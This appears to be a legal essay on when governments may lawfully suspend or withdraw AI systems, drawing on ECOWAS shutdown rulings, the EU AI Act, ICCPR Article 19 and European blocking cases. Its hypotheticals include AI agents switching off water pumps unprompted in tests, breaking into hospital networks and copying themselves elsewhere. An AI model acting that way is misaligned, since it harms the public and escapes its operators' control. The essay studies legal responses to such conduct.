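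Nigeria lost for the same reason in 2022, after it suspended Twitter. The government cited threats to the country's "corporate existence" and a separatist leader's use of Twitter, but no statute or court order. Chima, in *SERAP & Ors. v Federal Republic of Nigeria (2022)*, quotes the court's requirement that legislation provide for such a limit "expressly and specifically" and without retrospective effect. Guinea did not defend itself when bloggers and rights groups challenged its shutdowns around a referendum and a presidential election in 2020. The court entered a default judgment against Guinea and required it to enact safeguards, according to the summary in the legal database GhaLII, *ECOWAS Community Court of Justice* (2023).

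Senegal's case was harder for the court because the government could point to a statute. Senegal had suspended mobile internet in June and July 2023, during unrest over the conviction and later arrest of the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko. The government argued that its Electronic Communications Code gave the executive broad powers over networks in emergencies. According to Olatayo's *A Review of L'Association des Utilisateurs des Technologies de l'Information*, the court found no explicit and foreseeable authorisation for suspending mobile internet or blocking whole platforms. A law that permits these measures must specify the conditions, scope, procedural safeguards and oversight. The court also found that Senegal's laws lacked clear safeguards against abuse, according to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law.

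Senegal had to pay the two applicants 250,000 CFA francs each, about €380, for violating their freedom of expression and access to information, according to The Gambia Journal. Sums this small will not deter a government that wants to prevent unrest in its capital for a week. Olatayo points out that the court also cannot directly enforce its judgments. The judgments bind only the states that lost, but judges elsewhere can adopt the reasoning, which closely matches OHCHR's.

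A government must also disclose which law it relies on. The same court ruled for a journalist whom Nigerian police had detained while he covered a protest in August 2024. Media Rights Agenda's *ECOWAS Court Declares Internet Access a Right* quotes the court's holding in that case that authorities who restrict expression must "disclose the specific legal provisions" that authorise them to do so. A regulator that orders a chatbot offline under a confidential directive would fail this requirement even if the directive were precise.

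### Why the telecommunications treaty is not enough

Some governments rely on Articles 34 and 35 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union instead of a domestic statute. But Article 34 lets states cut off private telecommunications only "in accordance with their national law", so a state that cites it still needs a suitable domestic law.

Article 35 does not specify when a suspension is justified, who may order it or how long it may last. It also covers only international service, so it could not support an order against a chatbot that runs on computers inside the country.

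The best argument for relying on these articles comes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyberspace. The International Cyber Law Toolkit quotes its conclusion that Egypt's suspension of the internet in 2011 was "within [Egypt's] rights under international telecommunication law", even though Egypt had not notified other states. That conclusion covers only telecommunications law, and Egypt still had to meet its obligations under the ICCPR. The Toolkit reaches a similar result for a hypothetical shutdown, in which the state breaches the telecommunications treaty only by failing to notify other states but also violates Article 19. OHCHR suggests that member states consider revising the two articles to bring them explicitly into line with human rights standards.

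### An express power over AI models

The European Union has given itself the kind of power Togo lacked. Under *Article 93* of its AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks, like the models behind popular chatbots) "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce such a request by fining a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

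This is much better than a public order clause. Anyone can read it, and it names the authority, the companies it covers and the measures they may face. Its weakness is the condition for ordering withdrawal. The Commission may require measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" across the EU. The clause on withdrawal does not repeat that condition and has only the general requirement that the request be "necessary and appropriate".

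The Act's preamble helps a little. The passage reproduced in *Article 94*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, presents withdrawal as a way to enforce the Act's obligations and adds procedural rights for providers. A court would therefore probably expect the Commission to show that the provider had breached an obligation or that the model posed a systemic risk. But Article 93 sets no time limit on a withdrawal, and a court as strict as the one that ruled on Senegal might want the law itself to state the conditions and the duration.

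The power also has limits that matter in an emergency. According to the European Commission, the Act's rules for these models apply to any provider that places them on the EU market, wherever it is based. They would probably not cover a model that a company builds and uses only for its own experiments. Article 93 also does not let the Commission order network operators to block a service. A government would need another law to take such a model offline or to order such a block.

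A legislature writing a new power to issue AI suspension orders would have to settle at least five points. The precise versions below, including the figure of 14 days, are only illustrations.

| Point | Too vague | Precise enough |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A threat to public order | The system can help people kill or can disable essential services, and its safeguards do not prevent this |
| Evidence | The minister's belief that there is a threat | Written test results or incident records that an outside expert can check |
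| Who decides | The competent authorities | A named regulator, with a court's approval |
| Scope | All necessary measures | A named system or function, with no power to cut networks |
| Expiry | Until further notice | 14 days, renewable only after a fresh review of the evidence |

The law can define the harm without specifying the technology, as the first row does. This matters because nobody can predict how the next dangerous system will behave, and a law that mentioned only nerve agents would be useless against a model that breaks into hospital networks. Defining the harm lets officials respond to a new kind of system without giving them the power to switch off any system they dislike.

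### What an emergency declaration changes

A government with no suitable statute may consider declaring an emergency and derogating from the ICCPR. If it validly suspends part of Article 19, it no longer has to meet Article 19(3) for the measures the derogation covers, but it must show that the situation strictly requires each of them. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 29 applies this condition to how long a measure lasts, where it applies and what it restricts, so the government must answer much the same questions as under Article 19(3).

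Derogation does not remove the need for a legal basis. According to General Comment 29, a state that proclaims an emergency must act within its constitution and its other laws on emergency powers. It must also still provide an effective remedy for violations and honour its other treaties. This last condition matters in Africa because the African Charter has no derogation clause. Togo could have notified the UN of an emergency and still have violated the Charter. (The ECOWAS Court speaks of "derogation" in its Togo judgment, but it uses the word loosely for any restriction of a right.)

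The Committee says that not every disturbance or catastrophe threatens the life of a nation, and few AI incidents would. A government could make a strong case that one did if an AI system had cut off the country's electricity for two weeks in winter. It would not have a strong case if criminals had used an AI system to disable a single hospital's computers, although the danger to patients would be just as real.

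In the two-week blackout, the government would hardly need to derogate to suspend the AI system, because Article 19(3) already allows restrictions to protect public order and other people's rights. An ordinary law would help it more than a derogation. If it has no law on AI, it can ask the company to withdraw the system voluntarily, or ask a court for an injunction under existing law on product safety or computer crime. Parliaments can also pass short statutes within days when they have to.

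### Aims that justify an order

Preventing deaths easily fits the aims listed in Article 19(3). If a chatbot explains how to culture a dangerous pathogen, an order against it can protect public health and the right to life of people who might be infected. If an AI agent is shutting down pumps at a waterworks, stopping it protects public order. A government is likely to cite national security too, but that aim is narrower. The Siracusa Principles (1984), a non-binding guide by legal experts, reserve it for protecting a nation's existence, territory or independence against force or the threat of force. An attack on one town's waterworks would not normally qualify, while an attack on the national grid by a hostile state's AI system probably would.

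Some reasons for acting against AI are not among the aims permitted by Article 19(3) of the Covenant. The EU's definition of systemic risk, set out on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights, which mostly match the Covenant's aims. It also includes harm to "society as a whole", which is too broad to be a permitted aim. Protecting domestic companies from a foreign chatbot is not a permitted aim either.

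A government must support a permitted aim with evidence of the risk. Senegal said it was acting against "hateful and subversive messages", and the ECOWAS Court accepted in principle that public order can justify restrictions. But Senegal gave no specific examples, patterns or analysis of the risk, so the court did not accept that Senegal was preventing serious harm.

This standard is harder to meet when the harm has not happened yet, as will often be the case with AI. A government cannot be expected to wait for the harm, but it can show what the system can do. Suppose testers connect a model to an exact copy of a city's water controls, and it switches off the pumps in 12 of 40 trials without being asked. This is specific evidence about a particular system. The government would still have to show that the public version behaves the same way and could reach real controls. A minister's statement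 that advanced AI may one day threaten the water supply would not establish either point.

The UN Human Rights Committee requires a direct and immediate connection between expression and threat, but this test has to be adapted here. In the waterworks example, the danger comes from what the system does, and the users who lose it may have said nothing harmful, so it makes more sense to require a direct connection between the system and the threat. That connection is immediate enough to justify considering an order if an attacker could use the capability tomorrow and nothing else would prevent it, even if no one is likely to die tonight.

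### Does the right to life oblige states to act?

Governments may have a duty to act against dangerous AI, not just permission. Article 6 of the ICCPR protects the right to life. In General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee reads it as requiring states to take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies, provided the measures do not place a disproportionate burden on the state. A state can violate Article 6 even if no one dies.

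Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, extend this duty to the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability and that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is likely. Their argument depends on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and possibly irreversible harm. They argue that the principle, combined with the right to life, obliges states to regulate AI before anyone can establish how great the risk is.

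The argument is weakest where it moves from a possible threat to a foreseeable one. Druzin and colleagues rely on general agreement that the risk is not zero, but the same is true of many disasters that no state has a duty to prepare for. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey gives governments a good reason to investigate, but it provides little evidence about whether any particular model is dangerous.

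The legal status of the precautionary principle is also uncertain. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content, and it is best established in environmental law. General Comment 36 mentions a precautionary approach, but in a passage about the environment. Precaution can also count against an order. If hospitals use an AI system to spot sepsis early, switching it off because of an unproven danger could lead to deaths that the state has the same duty to prevent.

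Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to regulate, which a state could meet by requiring safety tests and incident reports. Such rules restrict expression very little, so a government can justify them on fairly weak evidence. Suspending a chatbot that millions of people use requires stronger evidence, because Article 19(3) puts the burden of proof on the state. The severity of the possible harm should count too. A one-in-fifty chance that a model will help someone release a deadly virus could justify a short suspension while testers investigate, but the same chance of a minor fraud could not. Any suspension also needs a basis in law, because a duty to protect life does not give officials powers that the legislature has withheld.

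In a September 2021 report on privacy (A/HRC/48/31), UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Michelle Bachelet urged states to impose moratoria on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights until adequate safeguards are in place. She also called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and the Human Rights Council has since taken up that language, most recently in July 2026. Her office therefore considered halting a dangerous technology compatible with its rejection of all blanket internet shutdowns.

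Bachelet was concerned mainly with surveillance, profiling and automated decisions about people, and she singled out facial recognition in public spaces. Her recommendation supports the general idea that a state may suspend an AI system until it is safe, but, like the Council's AI clause, it gives a government no legal basis for an order.

### Detecting a pretext

A government could also use safety as an excuse to silence an AI system that criticises it. The applicants in the Nigerian case said the government had suspended Twitter because the company flagged one of the president's tweets for breaking its rules. The court did not have to decide whether this was true, because the lack of a legal basis was enough to make the suspension unlawful. Under a statute like the one outlined above, judges could not decide the case on that ground and would have to examine the motive.

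Suppose a popular chatbot starts answering questions about houses the president failed to declare. The chatbot has also given users working instructions for making explosives, and the regulator suspends it on that ground three weeks before an election.

The judge should start with the dates. If the regulator tested the chatbot and warned the company months before anyone asked about the houses, the order is probably genuine. If it ran its first test the day after a newspaper printed the answers, the judge has reason to be suspicious. The judge should also find out how the regulator treats other chatbots. If a rival chatbot gives the same instructions but praises the president, and the regulator has left it alone, safety does not explain the difference. OHCHR says restrictions must not be discriminatory.

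How the regulator deals with the company may be the best evidence of the regulator's aim. A regulator worried about explosives will tell the company what to fix and lift the order once new tests show that the fix works. If officials also ask for changes to the answers about the president, they have revealed another aim. The regulator may reasonably refuse to publish test results that contain bomb-making instructions, but it can show them to the judge in private, and if it refuses to do that, it has not met its burden of proof.

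Sometimes both motives are present, as when the regulator sincerely fears a bombing and the president's office welcomes the shutdown. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights asked which purpose was predominant and noted that this can change over time. That approach is sensible for the chatbot too. An order that was lawful on Monday becomes hard to defend if the company removes the explosives instructions on Wednesday, the regulator confirms that they are gone, and the chatbot is still offline on election day.

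## Step three: testing whether the order is necessary

An order with a clear legal basis and a genuine aim is still unlawful if it isn't necessary. The official has to determine whether the order would reduce the danger and whether a milder measure would work as well. The second question overlaps with proportionality, but comparing all the available measures now is simplest, because the proportionality step then only has to weigh the order's harm against its benefit.

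### Do internet shutdowns achieve their aims?

Governments have supplied almost no evidence about whether shutdowns work, despite more than 2,000 recorded cases. In April 2019, Sri Lanka blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and other services after bombings that killed more than 250 people. Rydzak (2019), in *Shutting down social media does not reduce violence, but rather fuels it*, wrote at the time that no government had followed a shutdown with evidence that it had protected public safety.

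The spikes in violence that OHCHR reports after many shutdowns may not be caused by the shutdowns, because officials often cut the internet when they expect trouble. *A Bayesian Analysis of Collective Action and Internet Shutdowns in India* (2022), the Global Information and Technology Controls Hub's summary of a study by Michael Collyer and Joss Wright, reports that in India from 2016 to 2019, an increase in riots made a shutdown on the same day more likely. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, also found that Indian shutdowns fit a theory that governments target their political opponents, so the places that lose access may differ from other places in ways that affect violence.

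The best-known study of the question is *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019). (A bandh is a general strike called as a protest.) Rydzak matched daily records of thousands of protests in India's 36 states and union territories in 2016 with the location, timing and length of shutdowns. During a blackout, each successive day of protest was more violent than it would typically have been with the internet on. The effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent.

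Rydzak's explanation is that violence needs less coordination than peaceful protest. The organisers of a march have to tell people where to meet, which way to walk and when to go home. If they can't, some of the crowd may start throwing stones. This is plausible, but the study can't rule out that officials cut the internet specifically where they correctly expected protests to turn violent. It also covers only one year in one country, which Rydzak describes as an extreme case.

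Collyer and Wright's results support governments' case slightly more. Across India, the number of riots fell by 0.08 with each further day of a shutdown, according to the Global Information and Technology Controls Hub. At that rate, the count would take nearly two weeks to fall by one. Riots usually die down anyway, and this part of the analysis covers only days during shutdowns, so it can't show that the riots would have lasted longer with the internet on. In Jammu and Kashmir, which has more recorded shutdowns than anywhere else in India, the study found no such decline.

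The clearest case of a shutdown that achieved something is Myanmar's. Six weeks after the coup of February 2021, the military ordered phone companies to block all mobile data nationwide. Fertig, in *Technology of liberation or control?*, estimated how many people in each township had reliable mobile internet before the shutdown, reasoning that a blackout changes little where few people were online. Protests fell by about 25% overall and fell most in the best-connected townships, with a further drop of 8 to 9% for each additional 10,000 connected people. Fertig found no corresponding effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians, and later shutdowns had no significant effect even on protests.

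This design is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, although soldiers may also have cracked down hardest in well-connected cities during the same weeks. If the result is right, the first shutdown worked, but only against demonstrations. Article 19(3) does not permit restrictions aimed at stopping peaceful demonstrations, so a government cannot use this success to justify a shutdown.

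*A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (Ruohonen, 2021) also links shutdowns with fewer protests, using data on 125 countries from 2000 to 2019. But its shutdown variable measures a government's capacity to shut down the internet, not whether it did so, and the outcome is again political protest rather than violence.

These studies don't prove that shutdowns cause violence, but none convincingly shows that a shutdown reduced it, and the burden of proof is on the government. The Internet Society says there is "currently no evidence" that shutdowns restore public order. That goes a little too far, since Collyer and Wright found a decline of 0.08 riots a day, but a government would be unwise to rely on so small an effect.

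### Exam shutdowns

Governments that cut the internet during school exams ignore an obvious milder measure. OHCHR reports that civil society groups recorded 38 such shutdowns between 2016 and 2021. Almost all were nationwide, and several continued well after the exams ended. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports at least 16 more in 2024, in countries including Algeria, Iraq, Jordan, Kenya and India.

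Pupils can cheat online by looking up answers during the exam or by getting a leaked paper beforehand. Teachers can prevent most of the first kind of cheating by collecting phones at the door, without affecting anyone outside the hall. A shutdown on the morning of the exam does nothing about a paper that leaked the night before, and Access Now says leaks have continued despite shutdowns.

SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, recommends phone bans, specialised inspectors and tighter control over who handles exam papers. It reports that Morocco has used measures of this kind without shutting down the internet. A pupil caught there with a phone may have to wait up to a year to retake the exam.

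The Internet Society says research indicates that shutdowns do not prevent cheating, and cites *Internet Shutdowns to Prevent Cheating During Exams* (Cupler, 2022), a SMEX report that the Internet Society funded. The case against exam shutdowns hardly depends on that research. Even if a shutdown stopped every pupil from looking up answers, a country could get much the same result by keeping phones out of the exam hall. If pupils smuggle phones in, the government could search them more carefully, and it would have to explain why searches fail before it disconnected everyone else.

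### When an AI suspension order would work

The evidence on shutdowns applies only partly to AI. Protesters who lose Facebook still have their grievance and can talk to their neighbours, but an AI system stops when engineers switch off the machines it runs on. Its users can still adapt, though, and someone who wants to misuse AI will look for another model.

An order works best when the danger comes from a system running on machines that the recipient controls. For example, if a company's AI agents are breaking into hospital networks from its own data centre, the company can stop the break-ins by switching off the servers. To show that the danger comes from machines the recipient controls, the government needs a list of everywhere the system runs, including rented servers and customers' machines, and network records that trace the break-ins to those places. If agents have copied themselves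 elsewhere, the order will stop only some of them.

An order works poorly if the model's weights have left the company. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. A company cannot recall weights it has published or control stolen copies. The government should therefore find out whether the company has published or licensed the weights, and check its access logs and outgoing data for signs of theft. Because nobody can prove that no copy exists, a competent search that finds none should be enough, unless there is a specific reason to suspect a leak.

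Equivalent models can make an order ineffective as easily as copies can. If four popular chatbots explain how to make the same poison, a poisoner can switch to another when one is suspended. Testers can check for this by putting the same requests to the main alternatives, including models that people can download for free. Suppose the chatbot gives usable instructions in 40 of 100 attempts and no other model gives any. Suspending it would then remove something a poisoner cannot easily replace. If the others give usable instructions in 35 attempts, the government should act against all of them or explain what it would gain by acting against one. It should also check ordinary search engines, since the instructions may be easy to find there.

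Whether a single-country order can work depends on where the danger comes from. If a chatbot encourages suicidal teenagers to harm themselves, a national block will protect many of the country's teenagers, even though some will get around it. If criminals use the chatbot to attack the country's banks, the block does nothing about criminals abroad, and those at home can use a virtual private network. The government may be able to locate the attackers from the company's account records and the banks' logs. If most of them are abroad, the government needs the company or its home government to act.

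An order doesn't have to work perfectly, but the government has to be honest about what it expects to achieve. Suppose a model's weights are public, but running it takes expensive hardware and some skill. Suspending the free chatbot built on it will keep the model away from most angry teenagers, though not from a foreign intelligence service. That supports an order meant to stop impulsive attacks by amateurs, but not one meant to protect the electricity grid from a hostile state.

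Suspension can also make a danger worse. Kaye objected to shutdowns partly because the police need the network. Similarly, a hospital's security staff may be using an AI model to find weaknesses in the hospital's computers. If attackers have a stolen copy, suspending the official version takes the model away from the hospital but not from the attackers. Before ordering a model offline, the regulator should ask the likely victims whether they depend on it.

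### Measures short of full suspension

If a full suspension would work, the official still has to ask whether something milder would. The main options, roughly from mildest to most severe, are:

| Measure | When it may be enough | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the company | The company can fix the fault before anyone is likely to be hurt | The company refuses, or the fix will come too late |
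| Rate limits, which cap how much each user can do in a given time | The harm needs volume, as with thousands of fraudulent messages | A single answer is enough to cause the harm |
| Removing one capability | The danger comes from a separate function, such as voice cloning | Users can get the same result from the rest of the model |
| Restricting users | The company can reliably identify the people who are at risk or pose one | People use false or borrowed accounts |
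| Suspending tool access, meaning the system's ability to run code, open websites or send messages | The system does harm by acting on other computers | The answers themselves are dangerous |
| Full suspension | None of the measures above is enough, even in combination | Copies or equivalent models remain available |

The ranking can change with the service. If most people only type questions into a chatbot, suspending its tools affects fewer of them than limiting access to verified professionals does. Identity checks also affect those who keep their access, because some people will not ask about an abortion or an addiction under their own name.

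A government must show that the milder measures would not work. It can do this with evidence about the system, without first trying each one, because the last-resort condition that OHCHR sets for targeted shutdowns concerns what those measures would achieve.

The government needs a specific reason for each measure it skips, and a statement that officials "considered all alternatives" is not enough. Suppose a chatbot explains how to culture a dangerous pathogen. The company accepts the warning and installs a filter, but testers still get usable instructions in 12 of 200 attempts. A rate limit would not help, because one good answer is enough, and neither would suspending the chatbot's tools, because the danger is in the text. But restricting biology questions to verified researchers might work. To show that it needs to take the whole chatbot offline, the government would have to show that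 the company cannot check who its users are or cannot separate biology questions from the rest.

### When there is no time for milder measures

When a danger is moving fast, the delay from trying a milder measure first may itself cause the harm. Suppose AI agents are disabling the computers of another hospital every 20 minutes. If the government sends a warning and gives the company 24 hours to respond, the agents could disable the computers of 72 more hospitals by the deadline.

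The necessity test allows for this, because a measure that would take effect too late would not achieve the aim and so is not a real alternative. The government can go straight to a full suspension, but it has to reconsider the milder measures once the immediate danger has passed. If engineers discover that evening that the agents did all the damage through one tool, the government must explain why the rest of the system should stay offline.

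Governments nearly always say a danger is urgent, but their own conduct is a good check on that claim. A regulator that received the test results in March and issued its order in May had time to send a warning. The speed of the harm also matters. If a chatbot has occasionally given poor advice about medicines for a year, and nothing suggests the problem is getting worse, a few more days while the company installs a filter will usually add little to the risk.

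Preparation can make a full suspension unnecessary. A government can require developers to build separate switches for particular tools and functions, and to test them before an emergency. If a company has only one switch for the whole system, using it may be necessary at first, but a month later the government should be able to say what it has done to make a smaller measure possible.

### Precaution and uncertainty

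Officials may also have to decide before they know whether a system is dangerous. Article 19(3) has no separate rule for uncertain threats. The government can act before anyone has been hurt, but it cannot justify the order on the ground that nobody has proved the system safe, because that would shift the burden of proof onto the people losing access.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted a form of precaution in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about a gold mine that used cyanide near people's homes. It held that scientific uncertainty could not justify delay in taking effective and proportionate measures. The applicants, a father and son, had not proved that the cyanide made the son's asthma worse, but the Court still found a violation because the authorities had not properly assessed the risks and informed residents. The case concerned private and family life, so it offers only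 indirect guidance on freedom of expression. It also supports a duty to investigate more clearly than a power to shut down an activity. Even where precaution justifies a measure, the Court expects it to be effective.

Investigating an AI system usually means testing it. Suppose early results suggest that a new model can help people make a nerve agent, and a proper evaluation will take ten days. A ten-day suspension may be necessary if nothing milder would protect the public in the meantime. By the eleventh day, the government should have results. If it never ran the tests, it cannot rely on a doubt it could have resolved to extend the suspension. If it ran them and they were inconclusive, it may have a case for another short suspension, but it should be able to say which further tests would settle the question.

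The government should use the same period to find out whether the order is working. It can ask rival companies whether they have seen a sudden increase in requests about nerve agents, and have its testers try the models those users have moved to. If the rivals' models give the same help, keeping the first one offline is no longer necessary, however dangerous it turns out to be.

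## Step four: testing whether the order is proportionate

A measure can be necessary and still do more harm than good. At this step the official narrows the order to the smallest scope that would still work, then weighs what people would lose against the danger the order would remove.

### How long, how far and how much

In paragraph 67(c) of its report, OHCHR expects any shutdown to be as narrow as possible in duration, geographical scope and "the networks and services affected". An order suspending an AI system can be limited in the same three ways, though some are more useful than others.

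The limit on services usually matters most. An order can cover only one version of a model, one function or one group of customers. Suppose the newest version of a chatbot helps users break into other people's computers and the previous version does not. An order against "the chatbot" would remove both, but if the order covers only the newest version, the company can move everyone back to the previous one the same afternoon.

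Limiting the order to one area helps only if the danger is local. If a chatbot keeps sending people in a flooded district over collapsed bridges, the company can switch off its directions for that district. But if the system can attack computers anywhere, the developer's home government may have to order a worldwide withdrawal. The government should then count users abroad among the people the withdrawal harms, since Article 19 protects expression "regardless of frontiers".

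Duration matters because harm builds up. Most people can wait a day to ask a question, but a student cannot postpone a term's coursework. OHCHR finds that long shutdowns do particularly severe damage to health care, business and independent reporting. It also reports that several temporary blocks on social media seem to have become indefinite.

The three limits affect one another. A government might be able to justify switching off a chatbot's voice cloning for two months, but the whole chatbot for only two days. An official who has to make an order wider in one respect should therefore try to narrow it in another.

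### Blocks that also hit lawful content

The European Court of Human Rights has developed the most detailed case law on measures that affect more than their target. It applies Article 10 of the European Convention, which resembles Article 19 of the Covenant but binds only European states.

The first case began in June 2009, when a Turkish court ordered a block on a website whose owner, who lived abroad, was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The telecommunications authority said the only way to block the site was to block Google Sites, which hosted it, and the court agreed a day later. Ahmet Yıldırım, who published his academic work through Google Sites, could no longer reach his own website. He asked the court to block only the offending site, but the court accepted the authority's statement that nothing narrower would work. He still had no access in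 April 2012, although by his account the criminal case against the other site's owner had ended a year earlier.

In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, noting that the Turkish judges had not checked whether a less far-reaching measure was possible. They also had not considered that blocking Google Sites would make large quantities of information inaccessible and substantially restrict internet users' rights.

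Turkey had also blocked all of YouTube, from May 2008 to October 2010, because of ten videos. By June 2010 YouTube had made the videos unavailable in Turkey, but a Turkish court kept the block in place because people in other countries could still watch them. Turkey argued that it had no technology for filtering single pages on foreign sites. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities should still have considered the block's collateral effect. A government therefore cannot satisfy this case law merely by showing that it had no narrower way to block the content.

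*Cengiz* also helps in judging how much people lose. The applicants were three law academics who used YouTube to find material and share their work, and the Court accepted that they had no alternative to it. It contrasted their position with that of a man whose complaint about a block on two music-streaming sites it had rejected. He could easily have found the same kinds of music elsewhere.

The third case began in December 2012, when the Russian authorities blocked the IP address of an online collection of folk stories about cannabis. Vladimir Kharitonov's site, which carried news about electronic publishing, shared that address and was blocked too. Russian courts upheld the block without assessing its effect on him, and the Constitutional Court blamed the hosting company. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights compared blocking a whole website to banning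 a newspaper or television station. It also criticised Russian law for not requiring officials to assess a block's collateral effects before imposing it. According to Kharitonov, Russia was blocking more than 3.9 million lawful sites in this way by October 2017.

OHCHR quotes the rule from that judgment that a blocking order must have "no arbitrary or excessive effects, irrespective of the manner of its implementation". Much of the passage closely follows Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque's separate opinion in Yıldırım's case. He also argued that the law should limit the area and duration of a block, and that indefinite or long blocks are censorship. The Court decided a related case, *Bulgakov v. Russia* (2020), on the same day as Kharitonov's. The Russian authorities had kept Bulgakov's whole site offline even after the prohibited item was gone.

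These judgments are slightly weaker authority on proportionality than they appear, because in both Turkish cases the Court found the domestic law inadequate and did not examine the remaining conditions. Still, it criticized the Turkish judges for failing to weigh the interests at stake, and weighing them is the core of the proportionality test.

Other companies' products may depend on an AI model, as other people's websites depended on Google Sites. But the developer can usually limit a shutdown more precisely than the Turkish authorities did, because its business customers have separate accounts. It could close the public chatbot and keep a hospital's account open. Before signing the order, the official should get a list of what else runs on the model and find out from the company which accounts it can keep open.

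### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, has set out when a government may suspend an entire service in an emergency. In May 2024 riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over a plan to change who could vote in its provincial elections. Armed groups clashed, several people died, and prisoners in the capital mutinied. On 14 May the prime minister ordered a block on TikTok, which lasted from the next day until 29 May. The court's urgent-applications judge refused to suspend the block while the violence continued.

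On 1 April 2025 the Conseil d'État (2025) annulled the order. It did not rule out such blocks altogether. Where no statute provides for one, as here, the court's English summary, *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access*, gives three conditions:

1. The suspension must be essential for dealing with particularly serious events.
2. No technical alternative that does less damage to rights may be immediately available.
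3. The suspension may last only as long as the government needs to find such alternatives and put them in place.

The government met the first two. The court accepted that the riots were exceptional and that TikTok's algorithms were spreading calls to violence very quickly. The prime minister was entitled to block the whole service at first because no other technical means were at hand. But his order had no end date and made the block depend only on the disorder continuing. It did not require anyone to look for a milder measure, such as disabling some of TikTok's functions with the company's help. The court therefore held that the order disproportionately restricted freedom of expression and access to information.

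The block lasted two weeks, which is short compared with the shutdowns OHCHR criticises. It failed the proportionality test because the order did not commit the government to replacing the block as soon as a narrower measure was ready. With that commitment, a two-week block could have been lawful.

An order suspending an AI system "until the danger has passed" would have the same defect. A better order might suspend a chatbot until testers fail to get attack instructions from it in 200 attempts, or for ten days, whichever comes first. The company would then know what to fix, and the regulator would have to keep checking whether a filter would be enough.

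The decision is less helpful on legality. The court held that more than a century of case law on exceptional circumstances was foreseeable enough to count as "law" under Article 19. The ECOWAS Court, which expects legislation to authorise such measures expressly, would probably have disagreed. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that the ruling struck down the ban but confirmed that governments can use this power even during a declared state of emergency. A government outside France should not rely on the decision in place of a statute.

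### Do the objections to shutdowns apply to AI?

OHCHR has several reasons for presuming that shutdowns are disproportionate. Some apply fully to AI suspension orders, but others hardly apply at all.

The main objection to internet shutdowns is that they are indiscriminate. An order to take a public model offline is indiscriminate too, since everyone loses access because of what a few people do with it. But OHCHR also says that no restriction may impair the essence of freedom of expression, and an order against a model does not normally do so, because its users can still communicate through other channels.

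That reply weakens as a model becomes more popular. Losing a model with a billion users could be like losing one of the very large platforms, which OHCHR compares to a blanket shutdown. The users lose little if they can all switch to a rival within the hour, but many will have nothing to switch to if the rivals don't have enough computers to serve a billion extra people. The official should ask the rivals about their spare capacity beforehand.

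A second objection to internet shutdowns is that they put lives at risk. Taking an AI model offline doesn't stop anyone from calling an ambulance, but it can delay urgent care. Suppose 40 hospitals use software that relies on the model to decide which brain scans a doctor should see first. If the model goes offline without warning, a patient with a bleed may wait behind 30 people with headaches. The objection is then as strong as it is against an internet shutdown, and perhaps stronger, because the hospitals may have dismissed the staff who used to sort the scans. Keeping the hospitals' accounts open would avoid the problem. If the model is too dangerous to run anywhere, the official has to count the harm to delayed patients when judging whether the order is proportionate.

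OHCHR also objects that the harm from shutdowns often extends beyond the area and period they cover. This is partly true of orders to take an AI system offline. A small company that sells a translation tool built on the model may lose its customers in the first week and not get them back when the model returns. But a cut in mobile data stops card payments, deliveries and remittances all at once, and few AI models support that much economic activity yet.

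At the necessity step, the official has already dealt with the objection that shutdowns don't work. That objection counts against an AI order mainly if copies or equivalent models remain available. Suspicion of secrecy and pretexts applies fully to AI orders, because it concerns the government's honesty rather than the technology.

The presumption against an AI suspension order should therefore depend on how much people rely on the model and whether they have good substitutes. An order against a little-used model with several good substitutes should face no presumption beyond the ordinary burden of proof, while one against a model that hospitals, schools and much of the public depend on should face something close to the presumption that OHCHR applies to shutdowns.

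### An example with invented numbers

The final test weighs the harm an order does against the danger it removes. Governments tend to overstate the danger removed by citing the whole danger. If a filter would already remove nine-tenths of it, only the remaining tenth counts in favour of a full shutdown.

An example can show how much depends on this. All the numbers in it are invented. A model has 100 million users, and each of them has one session a day. In one session in 10,000, somebody uses the model to try to break into a computer system, which makes 10,000 attempts a day. The government is considering three orders:

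- **Remove the capability.** A filter stops 9,000 of the attempts but also wrongly refuses about 100,000 lawful sessions.
- **Suspend tool use.** The model can no longer run code or open websites. This stops 9,800 attempts, because the other 200 attackers copy out the commands by hand. It also spoils the 20 million lawful sessions that need tools.
- **Suspend everything.** All 10,000 attempts stop, and so do almost 100 million lawful sessions.

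Suppose also that losing a session costs a user 10 cents on average, mostly in time spent finding an answer elsewhere. The last two columns compare the first order with doing nothing, and each later order with the one above it.

| Order | Lawful sessions lost per day | Attempts stopped per day | Lawful sessions lost per extra attempt stopped | Average harm per attempt needed to justify the order |
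|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the capability | 100,000 | 9,000 | 11 | $1.10 |
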